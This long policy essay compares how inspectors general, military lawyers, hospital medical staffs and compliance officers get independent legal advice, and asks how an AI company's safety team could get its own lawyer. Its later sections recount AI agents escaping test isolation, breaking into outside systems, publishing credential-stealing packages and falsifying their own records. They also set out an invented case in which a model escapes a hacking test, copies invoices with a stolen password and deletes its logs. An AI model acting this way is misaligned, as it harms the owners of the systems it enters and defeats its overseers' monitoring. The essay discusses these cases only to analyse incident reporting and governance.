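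The judge advocates' memos seem to have had little effect on the legal analysis in 2003, but they later helped to establish who had warned whom. Because the lawyers had objected in writing, they had much more to show the Senate than if they had objected only by phone.

### The 2004 law

In October 2004 Congress settled part of the dispute about the chief legal adviser. Section 574 of that year's defence authorisation act bars Defense Department officers and employees from interfering with a judge advocate general's ability to give independent legal advice to the service's secretary or military chief. It gives the same protection to judge advocates who advise commanders in the field.

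Roche's order of May 2003 seems to have been the main reason for the law, since the memos on interrogation were still secret. The Air Force later withdrew the order.

The law might not have changed the interrogation decision. It protects advice to the head of a service, but Rumsfeld headed the whole department, and he had Haynes to advise him. It also doesn't require anyone to pass the advice on, so a general counsel in Haynes's position could still write a one-page memo that left out what the services' lawyers thought.

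Bush limited the law further when he signed it, declaring that opinions from the Attorney General and the Defense Department's general counsel bind all of the department's lawyers, civilian and military. On that view, a judge advocate may advise freely until the general counsel issues an opinion and then has to follow it. Four years later, Bush made a milder version of the same argument about inspectors general. An AI company that gave its safety team a lawyer would have to decide whether the general counsel could issue opinions that bind that lawyer. If so, the team would lose its separate advice whenever the general counsel overruled its lawyer.

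### Objections to having two sets of lawyers

Bush's argument for a single determination of the law also applies to companies. It is a good reason not to let a safety team's lawyer decide the company's legal position, but a much weaker one for stopping her from writing down why she disagrees.

Having several lawyers can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Beaver testified in 2008 that she had not expected her opinion to become the final word on interrogation for the whole department. She had assumed more senior lawyers would examine it. But hers was the legal opinion in the file that went to Rumsfeld, and Dalton's review, which might have corrected it, had stopped. At an AI company, the general counsel might approve a test plan because the safety team's lawyer had seen it, while that lawyer assumed the general counsel had checked it. The company could reduce this risk by naming one lawyer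 who must sign the advice for each decision.

An executive with several lawyers may choose the one who says yes. Rumsfeld received favourable advice from Haynes, while the services' objections went to other people. But this can also happen without separate counsel, because a company can ask another outside firm for a second opinion. A safety team that badly wanted to stop a release might likewise choose a lawyer known to read every statute strictly.

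Requiring that the decision maker see both opinions in full would help. If Haynes had been required to attach the Air Force's comments to his memo, Rumsfeld could still have approved the methods, but he would have known that Air Force lawyers doubted the methods were legal. A company could require its general counsel to send both opinions to the decision maker whenever the safety team's lawyer disagrees in writing.

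### The removals of 2025

When Congress was writing the 2008 law, the House bill would have allowed the president to remove an inspector general only for specified causes, such as neglect of duty or a felony conviction. The Bush administration threatened a veto over this and other provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General*. The administration called the restriction an "intrusion on the President's removal authority", as POGO reported. The House passed the bill by 404 votes to 11, but the final law required only that the president give Congress 30 days' notice and written reasons.

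The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that the inspectors general were divided over whether to limit dismissals to specified causes. The committee hoped that notice would deter improper removals, but acknowledged that it did not change the president's ultimate authority to remove them. In 2022 Congress strengthened the notice requirement by also requiring detailed, case-specific reasons.

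On 24 January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". He did not give Congress the required 30 days' notice. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight, reasoning that Trump could give the notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later.

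These inspectors general all had a legal right to separate counsel, but that right did not keep them in office. An inspector general's counsel reports to whoever holds the post, so after a dismissal she takes instructions from the successor. If an AI company dismissed its head of safety, the team's lawyer would be in the same position, and the new head could tell her to drop an argument that the old one had asked her to make.

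In February 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy, which had only an acting top lawyer. He told reporters he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Former judge advocates responded by forming a group to explain the effects on the rule of law, according to Military Times' *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026).

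The 2004 law forbids interfering with military lawyers' independent advice, and dismissing a lawyer because she might object arguably does that. No court appears to have ruled on this. The government could answer that the law protects the advice but leaves the president free to choose who gives it. Even if that is right, the next judge advocate general knows why the last one left and may hesitate to write a memo like those of 2003.

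Officials can also weaken a legal office by giving its lawyers other work. In January 2026 judge advocates began serving as temporary federal prosecutors in greater numbers than before, including in cases with no direct connection to the military. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force judge advocate, told Military Times that judge advocates probably looked like a useful resource because they "couldn't quit" if they disliked the work. Under the agreements that GAO described in 1995, the general counsel needed the inspector general's consent before giving the inspector general's lawyers extra duties. An AI company could easily weaken its safety team's legal advice by accident, for instance by moving the team's lawyer to a large acquisition for three months.

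### Powers that a safety team lacks

An inspector general's lawyer is useful partly because federal law lets the inspector general hire staff, subpoena documents and report to Congress. A safety team has only the authority that the company gives it, and managers can usually change that by rewriting a policy. They could also reorganise the team and reassign its lawyer. A promise to a regulator, like those OpenAI made to California in 2025, would be harder to undo.

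Inspectors general often spend months examining an existing programme, so their lawyers have time to research a question, whereas an AI safety team may have to decide within hours whether to stop a test. A judge advocate who advises a commander during an operation is a closer comparison, but the commander makes the decision, while a safety team often has to persuade someone else.

Some protections would be easier to create in a company than in government. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) recommends that AI companies protect members of their safety groups from removal, have the board ratify their appointments, and fund their work with dedicated money that does not depend on the company's growth. He does not discuss lawyers for these groups, but the same protections could cover them.

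Caputo acknowledges that US courts have become less willing to accept limits on the president's power to remove officials. He cites *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court struck down such a limit for the head of a consumer finance agency. But that decision rests on the president's constitutional powers, which a company's chief executive does not have. A company could therefore agree that only its board may dismiss the safety team's lawyer. This would protect the lawyer more than the notice Congress was supposed to receive in 2025, because the board could refuse the dismissal.

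## Hospitals: separate lawyers for doctors and separate compliance officers

Inspectors general and judge advocates work for the government, whereas many American hospitals are private. Like AI companies, these hospitals have managers who worry about money and lawsuits, and a group of professionals responsible for safety. In California, the doctors who oversee the quality of care can hire their own lawyers to represent them in dealings with the hospital. Many hospitals also keep their compliance officer, who looks for violations of the law, outside the legal department.

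### The medical staff

The Supreme Court of California's *El-Attar v. Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center* (2013) describes hospitals in the state as having a dual structure. A governing body oversees the hospital's operations, while a medical staff provides the medical services and is generally responsible for ensuring that its members give adequate care. The medical staff is an organisation of doctors with elected officers and its own bylaws. California effectively requires this organisation in hospitals with five or more doctors on the medical staff, because section 2282 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced on Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2282*, makes it unprofessional conduct for doctors to practise regularly in such a hospital if it has no rules providing for a formally organised medical staff.

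*Organized Medical Staff* (2022), an opinion in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, notes that a hospital's medical staff often consists mainly of independent doctors rather than hospital employees. They treat their own patients there, and a doctor who falls out with the administrators may be able to take those patients to another hospital.

Hospitals and their doctors usually want the same things, but they can disagree about money and control. *Hospital Counsel vs. Medical Staff Counsel* (Callahan, 2007) gives examples from the hospital lawyer's point of view. To have an anaesthetist available around the clock, a hospital may give one group an exclusive contract, which shuts out all other anaesthetists. Some doctors also invest in surgery centres that compete with the hospital.

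### The dispute in Ventura

At Community Memorial Hospital in Ventura, California, disagreements like these went to court. The doctors alleged that administrators had tried to influence a medical staff election in November 2002, changed the bylaws on their own and let doctors practise there without the staff's review. The board had also adopted a code of conduct that let the hospital investigate and discipline doctors, and had barred doctors with a stake in a competitor from leading the medical staff or voting in it. At one point the administration refused to recognise John Hill as the staff's president because he had a small financial interest in another entity, according to Albert's *California deal reaffirms medical staff autonomy* (2004).

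The hospital had also seized the medical staff's fund of $250,000, which came from members' dues and could have paid for a lawyer. The staff sued anyway in April 2003. Doctors' organisations helped pay for the case, according to California Healthline's *Physicians’ Organizations Help Underwrite Lawsuit Against Ventura Hospital*.

The hospital argued that the medical staff was just another department and therefore could not sue, according to the Alliance for Patient Safety's *Retaliation Against Physicians*, an advocacy page that favours the doctors. Some doctors sympathised with the board. Robert Ryan, chief of staff until March 2003, called the lawsuit a power struggle in which doctors wanted to make decisions that belonged to the board. California Healthline's *Ventura-Based Community Memorial Hospital Medical Staff a Legal Entity* reports that Judge Henry Walsh ruled in August 2003 that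 the medical staff was a legal entity and could proceed with the lawsuit.

The two sides announced a settlement a year later. The hospital agreed to return the $250,000 and to stop changing the bylaws unilaterally. It also accepted that the staff could use its dues to hire its own lawyer, even to take action against the hospital. The doctors promised to adopt a code of conduct and rules on disclosing conflicts of interest. An outside expert acceptable to both sides would review the hospital's prostate institute, including its use of freezing to treat prostate cancer. This was the only reported term about a particular treatment, so the dispute seems to have been mostly about who governed the doctors.

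It is hard to tell how much the doctors' lawyers contributed to this result. The board had asked the hospital's executive director to resign in October 2003, and the doctors said the chief executive who arrived the following April had eased the tension. However, the ruling that the staff could sue may have given the board a reason to change its management.

### What section 2282.5 provides

Walsh's ruling also led California's legislature to write the medical staff's rights into law. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the legislation in September 2004. Under section 2282.5 of the Business and Professions Code, which appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1456* (2004), a medical staff has the right to:

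- set and enforce standards for membership
- set clinical standards and oversee the quality of care, including by reviewing patients' records
- choose and remove its own officers
- collect dues and spend them on its own purposes
- hire independent legal counsel at its own expense
- write and amend its bylaws, subject to the board's approval, which the board may not unreasonably withhold

The medical staff's right to its own lawyer depends on several of its other rights. If administrators can choose the staff's president, they can choose who instructs its lawyer, and if they control the dues, they can stop the lawyer's pay. The Ventura doctors had accused their hospital of interfering with both the choice of president and the dues.

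The medical staff and the board must first meet and try in good faith to resolve a dispute about these rights. If that fails, and reasonable procedures in the bylaws fail too, the staff can ask a court to order the hospital not to obstruct the staff's rights, whether the hospital is already doing so or is about to.

The legislature left final authority with the board, but the board may use that authority only if it reasonably and in good faith believes that the staff has failed in a substantive duty concerning the quality of care. The legislature acknowledged that it could not define in advance what would count as acting unreasonably or in bad faith. A lawyer for the doctors can therefore challenge the board's reasons for stepping in.

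Medical staff at the University of California have a weaker right. They need approval from the university's governing board (the Regents) or its designee to hire a lawyer, although the university may not unreasonably refuse. The university argued that its faculty physicians already had access to legal counsel, malpractice insurance and internal grievance procedures, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Bill Analysis* (2004). These doctors resemble an AI safety team more than independent doctors do, because they work for the institution. The approval requirement means they have to tell the university they want a lawyer even when their dispute is with the university.

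### What the lawyer does and who pays

Much of a medical staff lawyer's work concerns the bylaws. *Who you gonna call?*, an article on the roles of medical staff and hospital lawyers, argues that the staff and the hospital should each have their own lawyer when they revise the bylaws, because they resemble two parties amending a contract. A lawyer for the staff might notice that a new code of conduct would let administrators discipline doctors without going through the doctors' own committee.

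Greg Abrams, a lawyer for the California Medical Association, told Albert about other signs that doctors were losing control. A hospital might decide questions about quality without asking the medical staff, or have outsiders review patients' charts without telling the staff. Administrators might also demand to attend the staff's meetings.

Callahan says most medical staffs are happy to use the hospital's lawyers for ordinary matters. For example, the staff and the hospital both want the hospital to keep its accreditation. If a doctor loses the right to practise there and sues the colleagues who judged his work, those colleagues usually welcome the hospital's lawyer and insurance. Callahan represents hospitals, so he has some reason to emphasise cooperation, but his account suggests that a medical staff can get most of its legal advice from the hospital's lawyers and still occasionally need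 its own.

He considers money the biggest practical obstacle. Some medical staffs have saved large sums from dues, while others would have to charge their members extra. If 200 doctors each paid $500 a year, they would raise $100,000, which could buy a lot of advice about bylaws but might not cover a long lawsuit.

A later dispute at Tulare Regional Medical Center, also in California, shows how expensive such cases can get. In 2016 the hospital's board replaced the medical staff's elected officers and secretly adopted new bylaws, according to the California Medical Association's *Medical staff prevails in legal battle over medical staff self-governance*. The medical staff sued, and a settlement reinstated the original organisation with its officers and bylaws. The hospital agreed to pay $300,000 towards the staff's legal expenses, and the two medical associations had already provided significant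 financial support, according to the AMA's *California settlement a big win for medical staff independence*. Section 2282.5 had been in force for more than a decade without deterring the board, but it gave the doctors rights they could enforce.

A lawyer for the medical staff may not help an individual doctor. In a proposed AMA resolution, *Aiding Members of Medical Staffs*, Gold (2024) asked the association to set up a procedure and resources for doctors who want to challenge a hospital's actions against them. A doctor whose colleagues want to remove her may need her own lawyer to oppose the medical staff.

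### The AMA's policy and the hospitals' objections

An AMA policy that dates from 1989 and was later amended includes access to independent legal counsel among the minimum rights of medical staffs (reproduced in Bombaugh, 2025, *Safeguarding Medical Staff Bylaws and Accreditation Standards in VA Facilities*). Under another AMA policy, which Gold attached to his resolution, the medical staff may hire lawyers at its own "option and expense". Doctors have more control over a lawyer they pay for themselves, but a medical staff with little money may have to rely on the hospital's lawyer in a dispute with the hospital.

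Callahan accepts that medical staffs can generally hire a lawyer even where no state law mentions it, but he resists the idea that doctors should have authority comparable to the board's. The hospital holds the licence and accreditation, and may have to pay if patients sue it for negligence. The California Hospital Association also argued for broad board authority in *El-Attar*, in a brief by the law firm Nossaman. According to Nossaman (2013), the court concluded that a board must give great weight to the medical staff's actions but may act alone if circumstances warrant it.

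Hospitals can also point out that doctors have their own financial interests. Callahan notes that doctors sometimes want the hospital to turn away new colleagues who would compete with them for patients. Their lawyer might then cite patient safety to protect their incomes. The Ventura board's rule about doctors with a stake in a competitor addressed a real conflict of interest, even if the board should not have imposed it without the staff's agreement.

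### Compliance officers outside the legal department

Separate counsel for the doctors probably would not have solved a later problem at the Ventura hospital. In December 2007 the hospital agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle allegations that it had given some doctors improper gifts, loans and payments for referring patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. The hospital had itself disclosed the arrangements, which dated from its former leadership, and it admitted no wrongdoing. Some doctors told American Medical News (2008) that the case showed why a medical staff should govern itself. But doctors had allegedly received the benefits, so the medical staff had a conflict of interest too.

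Hospitals employ compliance officers to catch violations like these. They typically train employees in the rules, investigate reports of misconduct and tell senior managers or the board what they find. In guidance published in November 2023, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services said that compliance officers "should not lead or report to the entity's legal or financial functions", as quoted in Compliance Today (2024). The inspector general said they should report directly to the chief executive or the board, and should neither give the organisation legal advice nor supervise anyone who does. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the inspector general wanted them free of other duties that might make it harder to identify and raise problems.

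Suppose a compliance officer finds that a hospital pays a surgeon $200,000 a year for advice he rarely gives. She would normally still ask the hospital's lawyers whether the payment is illegal. The general counsel can tell her he thinks it is defensible, but he is not her boss, so he cannot order her to close the investigation or leave the payment out of her report to the board. The hospital can therefore keep its lawyers from controlling who hears about the problem without hiring a second set of lawyers.

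Foley's *HHS OIG* (2023) points out that the guidance is voluntary, and *Risk Managers Valued in Compliance Program Guidance from OIG* says that no clear legal mandate prevents a general counsel from also serving as compliance officer. But Hall Render's *OIG Issues Highly Anticipated General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023) notes that the inspector general had already largely required the separation in corporate integrity agreements. Health care companies typically sign these agreements when they settle fraud cases with the government. In return, the inspector general usually agrees not to exclude them from Medicare and other federal programmes. Few hospitals or drug companies could survive exclusion, so they have a strong reason to accept the terms.

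Legal counsel still oversees the compliance officer in 15% of organisations, according to Kusserow (2023) in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*.

### One legal function or two

The main argument for separating compliance from the legal department is that the two jobs can conflict, a problem Kusserow warns about when the roles are combined. A general counsel may have to defend the company against an accusation that the compliance officer wants to investigate. If the general counsel approved the surgeon's contract, a compliance officer who worked for him would have to tell him he had made a mistake, and then ask his permission to tell the board.

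The inspector general's guidance lets the compliance officer report to either the chief executive or the board. A compliance officer who reports to the chief executive will often have the same boss as the general counsel. Reporting to the chief executive helps if the general counsel is hiding something from the chief executive, but it does little if the chief executive wanted the contract. She therefore needs a way to reach the directors without going through the chief executive or the general counsel.

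Separating the compliance and legal departments can duplicate work, since both may interview the same employees and study the same regulations. A small hospital may also struggle to afford two senior people. The two departments can give the board conflicting recommendations about whether to disclose a violation, but a board that receives only one recommendation may never learn that anyone disagreed.

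Separation can also weaken attorney-client privilege. If a compliance officer had sent out the questionnaire in *Upjohn* on her own initiative, the company would have found it harder to claim that its purpose was to get legal advice, particularly if her job description forbade her to give any. This is an inference from the general rules on privilege. A company can have its lawyers direct the most sensitive investigations and leave the rest to compliance, but the legal department would then regain control of the cases that most need an independent investigator.

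Another objection is that separating the legal and compliance departments divides responsibility. The inspector general's guidance partly addresses this by keeping compliance officers out of legal advice. The general counsel interprets the law, while the compliance officer finds out what happened and whether the company fixed it. The division is less clear in practice, because deciding whether the surgeon's contract is a bribe requires knowing both what the law prohibits and what work he did, and each department could leave the decision to the other.

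A company that wants one legal position can more easily add a separate compliance officer than a second lawyer. But the compliance officer is less useful when the legal advice itself is in doubt. If she thinks the general counsel has misread the law on payments to doctors, she still needs another lawyer to check the advice.

There is little evidence on the results of either arrangement. The Ventura and Tulare settlements show that a medical staff with its own lawyers can recover its rights, but not that patients received better care. Kusserow's figure shows how organisations arrange their departments, not which ones break the law less often. The effect would be hard to measure, because a good compliance officer may find more violations than a bad one. Companies that separated the functions under an integrity agreement had already been in trouble, so they may differ from others in many ways.

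### What an AI safety team could copy

An AI safety team is in a weaker position than an independent medical staff, whose doctors can take their patients to another hospital. A safety researcher gets her salary, shares and access to the models from the company.

AI researchers earn high salaries, so money might not be the main obstacle to hiring their own lawyer. A group of 100 safety staff who each paid $1,000 a year could afford a modest amount of regular advice. But their confidentiality agreements could stop them from showing test results and internal policies to the lawyer. The group would also need to authorize someone to instruct the lawyer.

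The team's legal status is a bigger problem. The Ventura hospital lost its argument that the medical staff was just another department, but an AI safety team is one, and managers can normally merge it with another team or abolish it. When the Tulare board tried something similar, the doctors could go to court because California law recognised their organisation and its right to choose its officers.

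Doctors employed by a hospital are a closer comparison. According to *Navigating Physician Employment*, a set of AMA training slides (Fan, Smith and Snelson, 2024), the hospital can dismiss them, control their pay and contracts, invoke a duty of loyalty and influence their future careers through references. Fan and colleagues maintain that the medical staff must still govern itself. But even employed doctors have licences and duties to their patients that do not come from the hospital, whereas AI safety researchers need no licence and usually have no patients or clients of their own.

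A company could give its safety team some of the same independence by contract. It could let the team choose a representative to instruct a lawyer, allow that lawyer to see confidential material, and pay the lawyer from a fund that managers cannot take back. The Ventura dispute shows why the fund needs that protection. The company would also have to decide whether the lawyer's client was the company or an association of its safety staff, because the client would control attorney-client privilege. An employer might insist on approving each request for counsel, as the University of California can, but a team in a dispute with the company would then need the company's permission to get a lawyer.

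The compliance model would be easier to adopt, because compliance officers are also employees who depend on the organisation they monitor. OpenAI could apply it directly to its Compliance team, which receives safety concerns from staff, by having the team report to the board and keeping it outside the legal department. Moving the safety team outside the legal department would achieve less, because its members usually work with engineers and researchers already. The Instagram staff did too, and a lawyer still told them to cut figures from their slides.

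A hospital's compliance officer can often check a payment or a bill against a detailed regulation. A safety team may have to judge whether a new model is too dangerous without a regulation to apply, so managers can more easily dismiss the team's findings as one opinion among several. The health department's inspector general can also threaten to cut off a hospital's federal income, while no regulator has comparable power over most of an AI company's revenue. California could still ask for a similar separation as part of a settlement with OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and if OpenAI agreed, a court could enforce it.

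## How each arrangement would handle a disputed incident report

When a model gets into someone else's computers during a test, the AI safety team may know exactly what the model did but still need legal advice on whether the company has to tell a regulator, and how soon. A hospital's compliance officer who finds a suspicious payment likewise needs a lawyer to tell her whether the hospital must report it. If company counsel sees no duty to report and the safety team disagrees, the team may have only a few days to get a second legal opinion.

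OpenAI may have faced this question over the June 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal, a government health website. The breach came to light only after the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most advanced models, but has not said whether it also reported the Australian breach. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

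Late notice can hurt the organisation whose system a model entered, because it can't check its records or fix the vulnerability until it knows about the breach. But the delay in reporting the Medicare portal breach does not show that OpenAI's lawyers gave bad advice, and their advice does not appear to be public. The lawyers may have seen no duty to report, staff may not have noticed the breach for weeks, or someone may have ignored advice to report it. A hypothetical case is a better test of what a different lawyer could have changed, because all the facts are known.

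### Five ways to give safety staff a lawyer

The table compares five arrangements under their usual terms, many of which a company could change by contract. The entries are inferences from the professional rules and cases in earlier sections, because no AI developer appears to have published terms like these.

| Arrangement | Client | Who pays | Who can dismiss the lawyer | Who controls privilege | Access to company files |
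|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyer assigned to safety | The company | The company | The general counsel, unless the head of safety or the board must consent | The company, through its management | The safety team's files and usually the legal department's |
| Screened in-house lawyer | The company | The company | The general counsel, unless the company gives this power to someone else | The company, through its management | The safety team's files, but not other lawyers' files on the dispute |
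| Outside counsel for the team | Usually the company, acting through the head of safety | The company | The head of safety, though management may overrule her | The company, through its management | What the company agrees to share |
| Outside counsel for a board committee | The organisation whose board it is, acting through the committee | That organisation | The committee | That organisation, though the committee may be able to keep advice from managers | What the committee can demand |
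| Personal counsel | The employee | The employee, a nonprofit or the employer | The employee | The employee | Only what the employee may lawfully show |

Outside counsel for the team is only partly independent, because a chief executive who dislikes the advice can probably end the contract. The company could make that harder by requiring the board's consent.

The company pays the lawyer in at least four of the five arrangements, but who can dismiss the lawyer matters more. A law firm has little reason to please the general counsel if it receives a fixed annual fee and only a board committee can dismiss it.

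### How screening works

Lawyers developed screening mainly for colleagues who change jobs. A lawyer who moves to a new firm still has to keep her old clients' secrets, and the new firm may be working against one of those clients. The ABA's Model Rule 1.0(k), quoted in CNA's *Lateral Hire*, defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter. The firm must impose procedures in time, and they must be reasonably adequate to protect the information the lawyer has to keep confidential. The State Bar of California's *Rule 1.0.1* requires "adequate" procedures, without the word "reasonably".

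Company legal departments count as law firms under these rules, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel (2019). If a company hires a lawyer from a competitor it is suing, her conflict could disqualify the whole department from the case.

A firm that wants to screen a lawyer would usually take these steps:

1. It identifies the matter and gives written notice of the screen as soon as practical, before any confidential information gets out. The North Carolina State Bar's *The Expansion of Attorney Conflict Screening* warns that good procedures may fail if the firm adopts them too late.
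2. The screened lawyer acknowledges that she may not discuss the matter with the lawyers working on it, and the firm tells those lawyers about the screen, as the D.C. Bar recommends.
3. The firm blocks her access to the files and, where it can, separates the two sides' offices and work.
4. It sets penalties for breaking the screen and checks that people are obeying it. The California Lawyers Association's *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2023) lists both among the things that help to show whether a screen works.

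An AI company would use the method for a different purpose. It would have one in-house lawyer advise the managers and another advise the safety team, and keep the two lawyers apart until each had reached a view. The professional rules probably don't require this, because both lawyers have the same client. Two California cases about public law offices are closer to this situation.

The California Court of Appeal's *Howitt v. Superior Court* (1992) concerned John Howitt, a deputy sheriff in Imperial County who challenged his transfer to a jail and his suspension without pay. A county board was to hear the challenge. One of the county's lawyers would argue for the sheriff's department, and the head of that lawyer's office, Thomas Fries, would advise the board and write its decision.

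The court held that one office could do both jobs only if it screened the board's adviser from the lawyer arguing the case. The office also had to prove that the screen existed, since Howitt had almost no way of finding out what its lawyers said to each other. The court said the screen would probably be adequate if the adviser had no potential involvement in preparing or presenting the sheriff's case and no responsibility for it. One of the three judges, Patricia Benke, would have presumed that the board was honest and required Howitt to prove that the county's precautions were inadequate.

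A safety team would be in much the same position as Howitt, because it can't see what happens inside the legal department. The company could apply the court's rule on proof by giving the team a short written description of the screen, including who supervises each lawyer and who can open which files.

The California Supreme Court's *Morongo Band of Mission Indians v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2009) describes a screen in more detail. The state water board wanted to revoke a tribe's licence to divert water. It assigned one staff lawyer, Samantha Olson, to argue for revocation and another, Dana Heinrich, to advise the board. The two had separate work spaces, computers, email accounts and telephones, though the two sides sometimes shared printers and support staff.

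The board also changed who supervised whom. Olson reported to Andrew Sawyer, an assistant chief counsel, and Heinrich reported to Craig Wilson, the chief counsel. Because Sawyer normally supervised Heinrich and Wilson was normally above Olson, the board barred each lawyer from inappropriate contact with the other's supervisor about the case.

The tribe objected that Olson was also advising the board on an unrelated river dispute. The court accepted this because the law required the board to separate the two roles only within each case. It distinguished an earlier case in which a city lawyer had argued before a personnel board and had apparently also become the board's main legal adviser. A company with a small legal department could therefore take a lawyer from other work to advise the safety team on one incident, but a lawyer the product team had relied on for years would be a poor choice.

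These cases don't give safety teams any rights, because they rest on the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a government body. The California Court of Appeal (2016) later refused to extend them even to an agency's conduct in litigation. A company that screens a lawyer does so voluntarily and can usually remove the screen when it likes.

### Why a shared supervisor weakens a screen

A screen controls information, but a lawyer who never speaks to her boss about a case may still know what he wants. The California Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *S.F. v. Cobra Solutions* (2006). Before Dennis Herrera was elected San Francisco's city attorney, he was a partner in a small law firm that advised Cobra, a technology company with city contracts. His office later found that a city official had deposited more than $240,000 in cheques from Cobra in the account of a fictitious business.

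Herrera told the lawyers on the case to report to his chief assistant and not to discuss it with him. They kept their files locked. He had personally billed Cobra for only 24 minutes spent reviewing a city contract. The court nevertheless disqualified his entire office, partly because the people under him could not help worrying about what he wanted. "The power to review, hire, and fire is a potent one," it observed. Two dissenting judges would have let trial courts decide case by case whether a screen was good enough, since hiring outside lawyers costs taxpayers money.

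The court distinguished two cases in which separate groups of public lawyers had the same nominal head. In one, the public defender of Contra Costa County was formally in charge of a second defenders' office, but he did not supervise or evaluate its lawyers, initiate their promotions or see their clients' files. In the other, each group's chief lawyer initiated hiring, dismissals and pay changes. In both cases, the groups were therefore independent enough to represent people with conflicting interests.

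*Cobra* is not a close legal precedent for a company dispute, because Herrera owed duties to a former client, while a general counsel who has only told the chief executive that no report is necessary has no such conflict. But he may not want to be proved wrong, and if he also sets the screened lawyer's bonus, she will have that in mind when she gives her advice. Blocking his access to her files would not solve this problem. The water board's temporary change of supervisors would help more, though she would go back to working for him after the dispute. A company could strengthen the screen by having a board committee approve her pay and any decision to dismiss her.

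### What California and the EU require

SB 53, the California law that also protects some safety staff from retaliation, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An incident counts if:

- someone accesses, changes or copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury
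- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers can face penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The report can be brief, with the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description.

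Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI points out that legislators wrote this definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. "Property" also seems to mean physical objects, so a model could copy a company's files without causing a serious incident under this definition.

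The European Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, and so does the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed. Neither binds a court, but the Commission enforces the rules for these models and has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code. Under Measure 9.3 of the code, the time for a first report runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

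- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

SB 53 and the EU code require reports to public authorities, not to the organisation whose system the model entered. Whether OpenAI had to tell Australia about the Medicare portal therefore depended on other laws, and the decision may have been left entirely to OpenAI. A lawyer could correctly advise that neither set of rules required a warning to Australia, even though the Australian government would still have needed one.

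### An invented incident

Suppose a California company that has signed the EU code is testing how well a new frontier model can hack, six weeks before the model's planned release in Europe. The model escapes from the test environment, uses a stolen password to enter a Dutch delivery company's billing server and copies 40 invoices. It then deletes the log entries that recorded the connection.

On day 0, an engineer notices the gap in the logs and works out what happened. The safety team stops the test and calls company counsel. They first consider whether anyone is in physical danger, because that would trigger California's 24-hour deadline. The server only handles bills, so the deadline almost certainly doesn't apply.

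On day 1, company counsel advises that there is no duty to report, because nobody was hurt, nothing physical was damaged, the model isn't on sale in Europe, and it deleted the logs during a hacking test. The safety team answers that the test was designed to measure hacking, not to find out whether the model would hide a real break-in.

On day 2, the team asks for counsel's reasons in writing, and the two sides agree on a one-page statement of what the model did. If the model had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, the first EU report would be due that day.

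Day 3. A second lawyer reads the page and gives an opinion.

Day 4. Someone with authority over incident reports makes a decision.

Day 5. The EU report is due if this was a serious cybersecurity breach.

Day 15. The California report is due if this was a critical safety incident.

Company counsel has the better argument in California. Only the fourth category could apply, and 40 invoices do not obviously show a greater risk of catastrophe. The safety team can reasonably reply that a model that hides a real intrusion could also hide something worse. But the Institute for Law & AI doubts that developers can judge this with confidence, and a court might not penalise a company for getting it wrong.

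The safety team has the better argument in Europe. The Commission's guidelines give cyberattacks as an example of a serious breach, and the code covers incidents to which a model contributed only indirectly. It is less clear how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". The institute thinks the Hugging Face attack was serious because the agents escaped their isolation, hundreds took part and some falsified their own records. The invented model also escaped and tampered with its records, but it acted alone and took very little. On the release date, some legal writers argue that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but that enforcement waits until launch.

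Counsel may also be cautious because of the possibility of US prosecution. The institute sees a "colorable argument" for applying the US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to break-ins by AI agents, although courts would have to resolve hard questions about intent. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that probably wouldn't stop a US prosecutor from using the facts in it. The AI Act allows EU regulators to share information with their US counterparts.

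California may settle most of this dispute by changing what companies must report. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face attack. The institute wants the state to require a report whenever a model circumvents its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if no one is harmed. Under the institute's proposal, the company would have to report the hypothetical break-in, and a second lawyer would have little to add.

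### The same dispute with each kind of lawyer

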